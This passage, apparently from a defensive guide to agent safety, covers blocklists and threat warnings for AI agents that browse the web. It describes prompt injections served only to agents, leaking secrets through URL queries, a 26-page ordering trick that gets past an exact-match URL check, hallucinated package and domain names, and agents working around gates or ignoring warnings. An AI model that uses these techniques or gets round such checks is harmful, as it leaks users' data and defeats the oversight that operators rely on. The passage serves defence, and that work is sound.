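A site can also send its injection only to AI agents. Common Crawl would not record it, and neither would a blocklist operator whose crawler looked like an ordinary browser. To expose this danger, a report has to include what the agent is instructed to do, where in the site's response the instruction appeared and what kind of software received it.

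### Addresses that contain private data

An agent can leak a secret in a URL's query without any visible step, since loading an embedded image or previewing a link is enough. OpenAI's example has this form:

`https://attacker.example/collect?data=<something private>`

A blocklist helps if it already contains the host that collects the stolen data, but an attacker can use a new domain or an account on a reputable service that records requests. The page may be blank, and a list operator's crawler has no secret to send, so it finds nothing wrong. Listing the exact URL doesn't help either, because the URL is different for each victim.

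OpenAI's January 2026 check allows automatic fetching only of URLs that an independent crawler has already recorded, regardless of the site's reputation. The match has to be exact because `attacker.example/collect` could be public and harmless, but the same address with a user's email in the query is not public, and fetching it would leak the email.

If an address is not in the crawler's index, the user may see a warning that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The user can still open it. This works when someone is watching, but the operator of an unattended agent would have to treat the warning as a refusal, which would block the agent from new pages and any legitimate address the crawler had missed.

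OpenAI says the check is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking user data through the URLs it fetches. It does not protect against harmful instructions on the page or a site that tries to manipulate the user, so OpenAI combines it with training against prompt injection, limits within the product, monitoring and continuing attacks by its own testers.

Even the narrow guarantee has a possible gap. Suppose an attacker publishes 26 pages, one for each letter of the alphabet, and waits for the crawler to record them. The attacker then uses an injection to instruct the agent to load the pages in the order that spells a private word. Every address is public, so each request passes the exact-match check, and the attacker reads the word from the order of requests in the server's log. With *n* public addresses to choose from, each request can reveal up to log₂ *n* bits, which is about 4.7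 bits for 26 pages and 10 bits for 1,024. Checking addresses one at a time cannot detect this. Software that examined the whole sequence of requests might, since few legitimate tasks require an agent to load dozens of nearly identical pages from one host.

The check also works better for web pages than for endpoints. The address of an API call often includes a specific search term or order number, so a public index will rarely contain it. An agent can also send data in the body of a request, which the check does not examine. The registration call to `api.example.org` in the earlier example could leak information this way even if its address had been public for years.

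Someone who reports a dangerous host to a blocklist can't know whether an agent's outgoing request contains information from the user's conversation, because only the agent's own software has both the conversation and the request. A shared warning can still help by naming the host that collects the data and describing the instruction that causes the leak.

### Names that nobody owns yet

Language models sometimes invent plausible names for websites or software packages. If nobody owns a name, an attacker can register it and wait for agents to use it. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a 2024 test in which Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models. Some invented names recurred, including a package called `huggingface-cli`. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Automated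 copying accounts for some downloads of almost any public package, so it is unknown how many people or agents the name misled.

A URL blocklist is badly suited to this problem because the invented package comes from the same registry as thousands of useful ones, and blocking the registry's host would stop most software installation. The list would have to name the package itself, which nobody can report as malicious until someone has published it.

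Unit 42 studied the same problem with domains and called it "phantom squatting". Its researchers wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and ran them on two small commercial models from 2025 at three randomness settings. The models produced 2.1 million different URLs. Threat databases already listed 13,229 of these (0.61%) as malicious, and 809,455 led to no working address. Unit 42 derived about 250,000 domains that an attacker could register from the URLs with no working address.

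The researchers used small, cheap models and designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The figure of 250,000 is also hard to reconcile with Unit 42's own breakdown, which classes about 87,630 of the dead URLs as having an entirely unregistered domain and the rest as being on domains that exist. Even if each of the 87,630 had a different domain, the total would be far below 250,000.

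The individual cases are more persuasive. On 8 March 2026 the models invented URLs at a domain resembling a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March somebody registered that domain and set up a phishing site there. In another case, the models invented a domain for a postal app, and 51 days later an attacker registered it and used it to distribute a malicious Android app.

Unit 42 concludes that attackers are exploiting web addresses that the models invent, but its evidence does not settle this. It found signs that the first attacker had built the phishing kit with an AI coding assistant, but that does not show that the attacker chose the domain with one. Fraudsters were registering a brand's name followed by "login" or "app" long before language models existed, and a model trained on human writing would naturally produce similar names. Unit 42 also gives no example of an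 agent that reached one of these sites because a model had invented its address.

A study of `llms.txt` files comes closer to showing real agents at risk. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that researchers at an Israeli startup examined 6,214 live domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 firms and large technology companies. They found 8,265 `llms.txt` and `llms-full.txt` files, the latter being a longer version. On 120 of the domains (about 1.9%), one file pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered.

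The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from large companies and startups. Each package also recorded the chain of programs that led to its installation, and these chains included coding agents such as Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

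This is stronger evidence than a download count because the packages actually ran, and the records show that agents were among the programs that installed them. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing. The sample also consists of large organisations that may have unusually extensive technical documentation.

Nobody had to attack these companies' websites. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* suggests that the dead references could come from typing and copying errors, renamed or abandoned packages, or documentation that a model wrote and partly invented. An instruction that was correct when written can become dangerous years later if the owner of a name it refers to gives it up and someone else claims it. In an interview that Schneier quotes, Alon Hertz, one of the researchers,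 wrote that "agents treat vendor docs as ground truth". Checking the documentation's own address would not have helped, because the documentation was genuine.

Service endpoints can also pass to new owners. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* found that 44.9% of the files advertise an endpoint for agents. If a company lets such an endpoint's domain expire, the next owner can receive whatever agents continue to send there, possibly including access keys. An allowlist makes this worse because the old entry will still permit connections to the domain under its new owner.

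A domain's registration date is the most useful extra fact. If a 2023 manual refers to a domain registered last week, its current owner cannot be the one the manual's author had in mind. For a package, an agent can compare the publication date and publisher with those the vendor gives elsewhere. Neither check proves that a name is malicious, but both work before anyone has reported an attack.

### What better lists would repair

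Many of these failures come from crude lists or careless checking, and some can be fixed. Redirects are the easiest to fix, because software can check each new address against the list before requesting it. This adds one lookup per redirect. A redirect then adds little danger, although the final address may still be missing from the list.

Finer entries help with shared hosts, as long as the gate can see paths. They help less when a single page contains both good and bad material. An entry for `docs.example.com/install/linux` would leave the rest of the manual accessible, but the second agent needs that page for its task. The same problem arises with a long forum thread that contains one malicious comment.

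Khodayari and colleagues recommend detecting prompt injections by their text instead of by the address that hosts them. They found that 54 templates covered 95% of their collection, so a scanner could catch many injections with a short set of rules. This would probably work well against the majority of attackers, who are careless. But the 95% figure overstates how well the method works, because the researchers assembled the collection by searching for known phrases. An attacker can also reword an injection in seconds to evade the rules.

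Faster blocklist updates would give attackers less time to use a newly claimed name. Unit 42 goes further and keeps a watchlist of the domains its models invented, so that it can inspect each one as soon as somebody registers it. In the cases it reports, this gave 18 to 51 days' notice. The approach is promising for well-known brands, but Unit 42 describes only six cases in detail and does not say how many harmless registrations its analysts had to examine. A watchlist also depends on guessing the right names, and would miss an abandoned package mentioned in a vendor's old manual unless somebody had read the manual.

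An operator could instead refuse every new domain for its first few weeks. The scam study by Kaur and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many other sites this would block along with the scams. Refusing every working site in its sample of newly issued certificates would have blocked about 136 others for every confirmed scam. That would be intolerable in a general web browser but could be acceptable for a coding agent, which seldom has a good reason to install software from a week-old domain.

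Two of the dangers remain however good the list becomes. A list cannot identify an address that is unsafe only because it contains a particular user's data. Its operator also cannot find an injection that a site shows only to agents unless someone visits the site as an agent would and reports the content they received.

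## Writing a warning: evidence, scope, confidence and expiry

The first agent has visited the altered installation page as an agent would. Its operator now has to record what the agent found in a form that other organisations' software can use. The fields below describe that visit, with the added assumption that the agent was checking the library for updates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | `https://docs.example.com/install/linux` |
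| Behaviour observed | The page tells readers to download `setup.sh` from `files.example.org` and to register at `api.example.org` |
| First and last seen | 09:40 UTC on 5 October 2026, on a single visit |
| Conditions | A coding agent on an update check, not logged in, reading the page as plain text |
| Evidence | Copies of the page from both days; hashes of the downloaded file and of the maintainers' file |
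| Confidence | High that the page has changed, moderate that the file is harmful, low for the endpoint |
| Scope | This path with any query; four other pages on the host looked normal |
| Expiry | 09:40 UTC on 6 October, unless someone sees the instructions again |
| Advised response | Read the page if the task requires it, but do not run the file or call the endpoint |

The behaviour field should contain only what the agent saw. "The page installs malware" would be a conclusion, because the agent never ran the file. A plain description lets the recipient consider other explanations, such as that the maintainers may have released a new version and forgotten to update the hash. The unfamiliar download domain makes that less likely but does not rule it out.

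The evidence should include the time of the last clean copy as well as the time the attack was first seen, because the attack began between the two. Here, the attacker changed the page at some point between the previous day's copy and 09:40, so anyone who installed the library in that period may need to check their machine.

The time last seen matters more to later recipients. Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* advises publishers to include the date each indicator was last confirmed active. A publication date is a poor substitute. Netresec cites the security company Recorded Future, which found that its scans discovered attackers' control servers an average of 33 days before other sources reported them. Most of those servers had probably gone by the time the other reports appeared.

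The conditions help explain conflicting reports. If an employee opens the page in an ordinary browser and finds the normal manual, either the maintainers have repaired the page or the server is sending the altered version only to agents. A recipient can test the second possibility only if the warning records what kind of software made the original request. The format in which the agent read the page also matters because the models Khodayari and colleagues tested followed injections more often in plain text than in other formats.

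### The warning as STIX objects

STIX, the standard format for threat data, spreads these fields over several linked objects. In OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), an Indicator contains the pattern for software to match, a Sighting records that somebody saw it, and Observed Data holds the underlying facts, such as the request and the saved page. Without identifiers and other routine fields, the part of the warning about the page looks like this:

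```
Indicator
  pattern:             [url:value = 'https://docs.example.com/install/linux']
  valid_from:          2026-10-05T09:40:00Z
  valid_until:         2026-10-06T09:40:00Z
  confidence:          85

Sighting
  sighting_of_ref:     the indicator above
  first_seen:          2026-10-05T09:40:00Z
  last_seen:           2026-10-05T09:40:00Z
  count:               1
  observed_data_refs:  the request and the saved page
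```

`first_seen` and `last_seen` are facts about the visit, while `valid_from` and `valid_until` are the reporter's advice about when to use the indicator. Software can confuse the two. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Indicator SDO* describes a product that copies `valid_from` into a field for the estimated start of the threat. An analyst using that product might conclude that the attack began at 09:40, which is only when the agent arrived.

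A reporter who leaves out the expiry date lets recipients, who know less about the case, decide how long the warning lasts. According to Elastic's *Custom Threat Intelligence*, Elastic's software retires an indicator at `valid_until` or when its creator marks it as revoked. If the record has neither, the software applies a default period set by the recipient.

The confidence value is a whole number from 0 to 100 that represents how sure the creator is that the record is correct. One scale in the standard converts low, medium and high to 15, 50 and 85. Each object has only one confidence value, so the operator should write separate Indicators for the page, the file and the endpoint. If one pattern covered all three with a confidence of 85, the guess about the endpoint would look as certain as the change to the page.

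STIX has a Course of Action object for the recommended response, but in version 2.1 it holds only prose. A person or a model must interpret advice such as "read the page but do not run the file" before a gate can reliably apply it as two rules.

The largest gap is in the conditions. A Sighting can identify what somebody observed, who recorded it and where, as OASIS's *Sighting of Observed Data* shows with an example about malware. "Where" means an organisation or location, though, not a type of client. Observed Data can include the request's headers, which may identify the browser or agent. STIX has no standard fields for the following details:

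```
client:                coding agent with web and command-line tools
page_format:           plain text
logged_in:             false
task:                  software update check
instruction_followed:  false
```

The reporter can put these details in a free-text description, which software cannot filter reliably, or define a STIX extension, which is useful only if recipients adopt the same one. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* sets out tests for exchanging standard content such as indicators, sightings, confidence values and courses of action. Two products could pass all of these tests and still have no common field for an agent's task. The task entry should be a general category, because the user's request may be private.

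Work on threat intelligence for AI has not yet filled this gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing practices were not designed for AI-specific risks and that defenders need new kinds of indicator. But its proposals mostly concern tampering with an AI system, such as suspicious model weights or altered training scripts, so they would help someone who downloads a model more than someone whose agent reads a hostile web page.

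### Choosing the scope

The reporter also has to decide how much of the web the warning should cover.

| Scope | What it covers in the example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact URL | The installation page without a query | Misses the same page when the link ends in `?version=4` |
| Path | The installation page with any query | Misses the same instructions elsewhere on the site |
| Host | The whole manual | Blocks sound pages |
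| IP address | Every site that shares the address | Blocks unrelated organisations |
| Campaign | Other pages and sites with signs of the same attacker | Depends on how well the rule describes the attacker |

The STIX pattern above has the narrowest scope and would miss the second agent's link if it included `?version=4`. Adding a wildcard after `linux` would fix that, but the pattern would then also match a harmless page at `/install/linux-arm`. A better pattern matches either the bare address or the address followed by a question mark and any query.

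Paths are particularly important on shared platforms. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing detectors on suspicious links from five social media platforms. A detector that read only the text of each URL found about 80% of the phishing links. Many of the links used shorteners or were pages on hosts such as `sites.google.com`, where a phishing address looks the same as a harmless one. A warning about one of these pages should therefore name its path.

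Chen and colleagues' own detector could apply warnings too broadly, because it labels a page malicious if it classifies any link on the page as malicious. This is sensible for the altered manual, which contains instructions to run the file. But the same rule would also label a security article malicious if it linked to the file as an example. A warning should record whether the page only links to an unsafe destination or also encourages readers to use it.

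An IP address is usually too broad a scope for a warning. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, tracked 286,237 phishing URLs over five months and found that 99.8% of the associated IP addresses belonged to content delivery networks, web firewalls or cloud services. Many customers share these addresses, so blocking one would also block unrelated sites.

### From one URL to a campaign

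A campaign is a set of sites that an attacker runs with common tools or infrastructure. A warning that describes what those sites share can cover addresses that nobody has reported yet. *PhishLumos*, the system behind the 77,391 newly found URLs discussed earlier, uses a team of language-model agents to write such descriptions. The agents start with one URL and investigate its scan history, certificates, the domain's past addresses and other domains at the same IP address. If the page returns an error or redirects to a harmless site, they investigate further but don't treat this as proof of phishing. They write a rule only if they find connected evidence, such as a shared certificate or a common registration pattern.

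The test used 6,020 URLs from 103 campaigns, which analysts at JPCERT/CC, Japan's national incident response team, had verified between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated scanners could not retrieve the phishing content for 77% of the URLs. Even so, the rules covered an average of 93% of the known URLs in each campaign, with a median of 100%. The analysis took about a minute and cost about 25 US cents per URL.

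The rules varied in scope. One matched an unusual string in the URL's path and found 540 new URLs. Another covered every site on one operator's network that had a certain domain ending, and found 4,118. Each example had a start and end date, which stops a broad rule from applying indefinitely.

The system's success depended mostly on testing several rules. It normally proposes seven to ten, runs a sample search with each and has a model judge whether the results fit the campaign. In a test where it produced a single rule without this check, median coverage fell from 100% to 2.2%. A reporter who publishes one plausible description of a campaign without testing it could easily miss most of the sites.

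Two checks found few false positives, but neither was likely to include the small sites on the attacker's network that a broad rule would mainly harm. In one, the system produced a rule for one of 1,000 safe URLs. The other compared the system's results with a list of top-ranking websites and found no false positives. No security engine flagged a fifth of the new URLs, which may include both well-hidden phishing sites and harmless sites on the attacker's network.

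The researchers also report that the rules identified campaigns a median of 192.8 hours (about eight days) before JPCERT/CC verified them. This cannot have been a live result, because the model that ran the agents dates from April 2025, after the last URL in the data. The lead time was presumably reconstructed from historical records, and a live system might not have had the same records in time.

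In the running example, a campaign rule should start from `files.example.org`, because the attacker used the manual's host but doesn't own it. If a second library's manual tells readers to run a file from that domain, the rule can connect the two attacks even though the manuals have nothing else in common.

### Exact and similar files

For the file, the equivalent choice is between an exact hash, which covers one version of `setup.sh`, and a similarity hash, which tolerates small changes. Krawczyk and colleagues review several similarity methods, including TLSH, which counts short byte sequences throughout a file and condenses their relative frequencies into a short digest.

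An altered installer is a difficult case for this method. If an attacker added one harmful line to the maintainers' 200-line script, the result would resemble the genuine installer more than it resembled other malware. A similarity rule based on the harmful file could then block the genuine installer too. The gate should therefore check whether a download's hash exactly matches the maintainers' hash before applying any similarity rule.

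In their review, Krawczyk and colleagues suggest combining exact hash lookups with similarity searches, but they don't test the combination. A warning could justify blocking a file whose hash matches exactly, and only investigating a file that is similar. Trivial edits would then evade the block more easily, but the warning wouldn't block every later release of a library.

### What one report is worth

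A reporter's accuracy can easily be mistaken for the probability that a particular warning is correct. Suppose that 1% of the destinations an agent considers are unsafe, and that a reporter flags 90% of unsafe destinations and 2% of safe ones. Among 10,000 destinations, the reporter flags 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 288 reports are correct, or about 31%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

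**P(unsafe given a report) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 31%**

Now suppose a second, equally accurate reporter independently examines the 288 flagged destinations. This reporter flags 81 of the 90 unsafe ones and about four of the 198 safe ones. A destination flagged by both reporters has about a 95% chance of being unsafe (81 / (81 + 4) ≈ 0.95).

If the other reporter merely copies the original reports, the probability remains 31%, because the copies include all 90 correct reports and all 198 mistakes. The same is true however many reporters copy them.

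Many pairs of reports are only partly independent, because reporters may use the same detector or read the same source. Suppose the second reporter flags 95% of the unsafe destinations already on the list but also half of the safe ones on it. That gives about 86 correct reports and 99 mistakes, so a destination flagged by both reporters has a 46% chance of being unsafe, even though each reporter is right about the great majority of destinations.

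A warning that records the time, client and evidence for each observation can help recipients detect copying. The number of feeds that carry an indicator is a poor measure of independent confirmation, because feeds often import from one another. Agents with memories could also copy evidence in a less obvious way. If Chen and colleagues' detector finds enough similar cases in its memory, it saves time by returning their majority verdict without a full investigation. A feed that counted this verdict as a new sighting would be counting old evidence again.

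The starting probability also affects the result. If 0.1% of pages on established documentation sites were unsafe, a single report from the same reporter would raise the probability to 4%. If 10% of links in unsolicited email were unsafe, one report would raise it to 83%. An unsupported report about a well-known manual therefore deserves more scepticism than one about a link from a stranger.

The evidence field is more useful than the confidence number because recipients can check the evidence themselves. For example, a recipient can download `setup.sh` without running it and compare its hash with the one the maintainers published. If the hashes differ, the recipient doesn't have to rely on the reporter's general accuracy for that part of the warning. How probable the danger must be before an agent refuses an action is a separate question, because it depends on how much harm each possible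 mistake would do.

MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat data, scores trust from 0 to 100. MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019) describes how the platform calculates a base score from tags. If a "completely reliable" source has a value of 100 and a phishing tag has a value of 75, weighting them equally gives a base score of 87.5. The score is useful for ranking but is not a probability, since a warning from a fully trusted source can score 100 even when Bayes' rule gives it a 31% chance of being right.

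*Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues, 2019) describes a setting that lowers the score of a source whose reputation has suffered, for instance because attackers have taken it over. The scoring system ignores the tag "confidence cannot be evaluated" instead of counting it as zero, which is sensible because a reporter who cannot judge a claim has not given evidence against it.

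### How long unsafe sites last

To choose an expiry date, the reporter needs some idea of how long the danger will last. Lee and colleagues took phishing URLs from the APWG industry feed and revisited each site every 30 minutes until three visits in a row failed. The table shows how long the sites stayed online after entering the feed.

| Imitated brand | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| US Postal Service | 1.8 hours | 44 hours |
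| DHL | 1.9 hours | 62 hours |
| Facebook | 8.7 hours | 57 hours |
| Instagram | 12.6 hours | 54 hours |
| All 1,654 brands | 5.5 hours | 54 hours |

Half of the sites were gone within five and a half hours, but one lasted more than 38 days, so no single expiry period suits every warning. If every warning lasted 54 hours, the sites' mean lifetime, half would remain active for at least two days after the site had disappeared, while the longest-lived sites would outlast their warnings by weeks.

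The median is probably safer to use. Lee and colleagues also give separate means for sites that Google Safe Browsing detected (56 hours) and those it did not (36 hours). Weighted by the number of sites in each group, these give an overall mean of about 40 hours, not 54.

Many warnings arrive too late to help. Safe Browsing detected 18.4% of the sites studied, and 84% of those detections came after the site was already gone. These figures are for the downloadable version of the list, so real-time checks might have done better.

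The study also found that sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median lifespan of 17 days, compared with 1.9 hours for those that changed once. Lee and colleagues conclude that visual changes help sites stay online longer. The reverse is at least as plausible, since a site that stays online for weeks has more time to change. Either way, a warning that identifies a page by its appearance may stop matching while the page is still dangerous.

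Other threats have very different lifespans. Netresec cites a 2022 study in which 90% of the control servers for one kind of botnet lasted less than five days. It also says that medium and large organisations often repair a hacked website within a couple of days, but gives no measurements. Prompt injections can last far longer, and often lasted more than a year in the pages Khodayari and colleagues studied.

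### A score that declines with age

An expiry date treats a warning as fully valid until a certain minute and worthless afterwards. MISP instead reduces its score gradually:

**score = base × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))**

Here *t* is the time since the last sighting, τ (tau) is the lifetime after which the score reaches zero, and δ (delta) is the decay speed. With a low δ, the score stays high at first and falls steeply near the end, while with a high δ it falls mostly early.

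Suppose the base score is 80, the lifetime is seven days and the last sighting was 3.5 days ago, so t/τ is 0.5. With δ = 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the score is 80 × (1 − 0.25) = 60. With δ = 2, the exponent is 0.5 and the score is 80 × (1 − 0.707), or about 23.

| Days since last sighting | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 78 | 69 | 50 |
| 3.5 | 60 | 40 | 23 |
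| 6 | 21 | 11 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An operator can also set a threshold below which a warning expires. With a threshold of 30, which MISP uses in an example, the warning would last about 5.5 days if δ were 0.5 and 2.7 days if δ were 2.

*Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018) rejects simpler formulas for lowering a warning's score over time. A straight-line decline takes off the same number of points every day. An exponential decline is always steepest at the start, and the user cannot set its speed and end date separately. The researchers wanted a malicious IP address's score to fall slowly at first, because the attacker is probably still using the address, and faster later. By then other organisations will have blocked it, the attacker may have moved on, and the internet provider may have given it to an innocent customer.

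Copying the decay parameter δ from the examples in Mokaddem and colleagues' paper may give the wrong result. They use δ = 0.55 for a score of 80 that should halve after 48 hours of a seven-day lifetime, but with that value their formula gives about 72 at 48 hours instead of 40. The correct value is about 1.8, and 0.55 is its reciprocal, 1/δ. Their value of 1.3 for phishing URLs has the same problem and should be about 0.74.

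The researchers chose the phishing settings from the sighting histories of 583,783 URLs. They treated long-lived URLs as outliers and set the lifetime at five days. In a two-month simulation on the same data, nearly 60% of removals were correct, but about 40% came too early. This is a poor result for protection, but the simulated detection system can hold only a limited number of entries, so it may have to drop a live threat to make room for a newer one.

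Knowing who the attacker is can help in judging how long a warning should last. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the standard MISP formula gave a score of 64 to an 18-day-old domain attributed to APT29, an espionage group, while a version adjusted for how quickly that group abandons its domains gave 3.25. But the person who first reports an altered page rarely knows who altered it.

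### How a sighting resets the clock

When somebody reports a new sighting, MISP restores the base score and restarts the decay. In the example with δ = 0.5, a sighting after 3.5 days raises the score from 60 back to 80, and the score then reaches zero on day 10.5 instead of day 7. Repeated sightings can therefore keep a persistent threat on record for months, even if its initial lifetime is short.

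This works only if people report sightings, and many communities report very few. In January 2018, the MISP community that Iklody and colleagues describe had shared 1,048,405 pieces of threat data but recorded only 10,219 sightings. Even if each sighting was of a different item, fewer than 1% of the items had one. The scores of nearly all the others would have declined regardless of what the attacker was doing.

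The definition of a sighting is a bigger problem for the altered manual. Many systems record a sighting whenever a listed URL appears in network traffic. People and agents open a popular installation page all day, so these matches would keep restarting the warning's expiry period long after the maintainers had repaired the page. For a legitimate page, only a visit that finds the harmful instructions again should count as a sighting.

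If all agents follow the warning and refuse to open the page, none of them sees the instructions, and the score falls to zero even though the attack continues. Somebody therefore has to check the page periodically, preferably by sending a restricted agent that cannot run the file or send credentials.

### Two ways to get the expiry wrong

Suppose the maintainers repair the manual at 15:00 on 5 October. A warning with a base score of 80, a seven-day lifetime, δ = 0.5 and a threshold of 30 will remain active until late on 10 October, so agents may refuse correct installation instructions for more than five days. Netresec also points out that repeated false alarms make analysts more likely to overlook a real one.

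Suppose the attacker still has a password for the site and restores the harmful instructions on 13 October. The warning has expired, so it won't protect the next agent. The security company Dragos observed something similar in April 2021, when an attacker it calls STIBNITE moved its infrastructure six times in a week and then returned to addresses that defenders already knew. Lee and colleagues found that 3.2% of phishing sites came back online after three consecutive failed visits. The true share may be higher, because their crawler was designed to stop checking a site at that point.

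Dragos recommends keeping indicators indefinitely where possible, while Netresec recommends removing an IP address about two weeks after its last sighting and a domain perhaps a little later. Each policy suits a different kind of destination. In Lee and colleagues' data on the ten most imitated brands, 67% of phishing domains disappeared because their names no longer led to any address. Continuing to block a dead domain that belonged to an attacker does almost no harm, but if a page has been repaired or an IP address reassigned, the block harms legitimate users every day.

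The parts of the example therefore need different expiry dates. The warning about the manual should last about a day before someone rechecks the page. The one about `files.example.org` could stay in place several weeks after the last sighting, unless the site turns out to belong to another victim. The file's hash can be kept much longer, because any file that matches it will contain the same bytes. SANS reports that hashes outlasted domains for all three attack groups it studied, while Paine ranks hashes as the easiest indicator to change. These can both be true if attackers often don't bother to change them.

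The maintainers could shorten the first of these periods by announcing the repair. Iklody and colleagues describe an "expiration sighting", in which an organisation that knows when a threat will end shares the date. In 2019, using these reports in MISP's scores was still listed as future work. A recipient should also confirm the repair with an agent like the one that found the problem.

After the page is repaired, the operator should keep the old record but stop applying its advice. Revoking an Indicator in STIX is permanent, so a second attack on the page would need a new Indicator. The new Indicator should refer to the old record, because a page that an attacker has altered once should start with a higher estimated probability of compromise than the rest of the manual.

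## Delivering a warning to an agent

At 11:40 the second agent is about to open the altered installation page, and its operator's software has the first agent's warning. The warning can reach the agent in three ways. A gate can turn it into rules and enforce them. A lookup tool can return it when the agent looks up the page. The software can add it to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it chooses its next action.

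| Route | Added delay | If the warning service is down | Can the model ignore or misread the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Almost none with a local copy of the warnings; up to a fixed time limit with a remote checker | A preset rule applies: let requests through, stop them, or use the last saved copy | It cannot override a block, but it may look for a way around it |
| Lookup tool | A network request and at least one extra model step | The model receives an error and decides what to do | Yes. It can also skip the lookup |
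| Text in context | A little more text to process | The warning is missing, and the model may not know that | Yes, although it always receives the text |

### A gate that enforces the warning

With a gate, the second agent's visit would go like this:

1. The agent requests `https://docs.example.com/install/linux?version=4`, and the gate holds the request.
2. The gate finds the warning for this path and checks that it has not expired.
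3. The operator's rules for this warning let the agent read the page but not run the file or call the endpoint, so the gate releases the request.
4. The agent reads the page and tries to follow the instructions. The gate refuses the call to `api.example.org` and withholds `setup.sh` if its hash matches the one in the warning.

Many installation commands pipe a download straight into a shell, so the gate has to hold the complete file until it has checked the hash. If it refuses the file, it should tell the agent that the refusal was deliberate.

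Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, lets customers attach an outside checker that can block an agent's actions. Microsoft says that before the agent acts, Copilot Studio sends the checker the agent's plan, the user's prompt, the chat history and the values the agent intends to give each tool. The checker has one second to answer. If it blocks the action, the agent stops and tells the user.

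Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025) reported that, in September 2025, a request was approved if the checker did not respond before the deadline. This keeps agents working during an outage, but removes the protection without anyone noticing. If a checker missed the deadline once in 200 requests, an agent that made 1,000 requests a day would make about five unchecked. An attacker who could slow the checker could raise that number. The security company Pangea, whose product can serve as the checker, describes the result of a timeout as a setting, which suggests that operators can now choose something other than approval.

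Pangea also describes two limits that matter for contextual warnings. First, the checker can only allow or block a whole tool call. If a rule would change the request, for example by removing private data, Pangea's product records the problem and lets the original request through. Second, the checker runs before the tool does, so it never receives the tool's output. It could block the second agent's call to the endpoint, but it could not read the altered page or hash a downloaded file.

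A gate that keeps its own copy of the warnings avoids most of the delay and can still use them during an outage, although they become older. It could also treat actions differently during an outage, for instance by letting the agent read pages but not run new files.

In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues for enforcement in code in general, because detecting attacks makes them less likely to succeed but does not remove any class of attack. He considers even a 1% failure rate too high for an agent with access to a user's email and bank. Vardanyan founded a company that makes a browser agent, and he bases the argument partly on a year of running it. The argument is strongest for actions that a rule can describe exactly, such as running a file with a known hash. It is weaker for a page that mixes sound and harmful instructions, because someone or something still has to tell them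 apart.

### A lookup tool the agent can call

In a demonstration by Cisco Talos, the programmer gives the model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a description of the lookup tool and instructions to reason in a fixed cycle of question, thought, action and observation. When the model calls the tool, ordinary code finds any domain names in the text, logs in to Cisco's Umbrella service and requests each domain's reputation and category. The code turns the results into sentences, which the model reads before giving its advice.

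Along with data, the sentences include guidance that known malicious domains are never safe, that domains with a good reputation usually are, and that an unknown domain might be safe if Umbrella has put it in a category. The model is less likely to misread these sentences than a bare score. But a category describes what a site is about, which is poor evidence that the site is harmless, since a phishing site can be about banking.

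The larger problem is that the tool looks up only domains. It would return a good reputation for `docs.example.com`, and the second agent would probably conclude that the altered page was safe. A lookup tool for contextual warnings has to accept the full path and the intended action, because reading this page and running the file it recommends require different answers.

Cisco Talos gives no figures for delay or outages. For each lookup, the agent has to write the request, wait for the service and read the reply, which normally means another run of the model. If each lookup took two seconds, an agent that opened fifty pages would need an extra 100 seconds. In an outage, the tool can return an error, but the model may treat "lookup failed" much like "nothing found" and continue.

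Cisco sells Umbrella, so Cisco Talos has an interest in agents that consult it. But this does not explain why Talos prefers a lookup to a gateway, because Umbrella can also work as a filtering DNS service, and Cisco would supply the data either way. The argument that agents should learn to make good decisions is more doubtful, because nothing in the demonstration retrains the model or saves what it found for the next task. The real advantage of a lookup is that the model can combine the answer with what it knows about the task, such as whether it has another source for the same software.

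If a model has to look up destinations itself, it may not do so. Software can instead run the lookup automatically whenever the agent tries to open a destination, and return the result before the page. The model then always receives the warning, although it can still disregard it.

### Warning text in the model's context

A busy feed contains too many warnings to load at the start of a task. If each warning took 150 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), 10,000 warnings would fill 1.5 million tokens, nearly all of them about sites the agent will never visit. The software therefore has to wait for the agent to name a destination, then find the matching warning and insert it into the model's context ahead of the page.

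Adding a warning to the model's input takes very little time, since the model was going to run anyway, and lets the model change its plan before it reads the attacker's instructions. But software that can match a destination to a warning needs little more to block that destination, so when a warning identifies a specific file or endpoint to avoid, there is little reason not to block it as well.

A page with no warning looks the same to the model whether the feed has no record of the page or the software could not reach the feed, so an outage is easy to miss. In both cases, the software should insert a line identifying which happened.

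### How well models judge URLs for themselves

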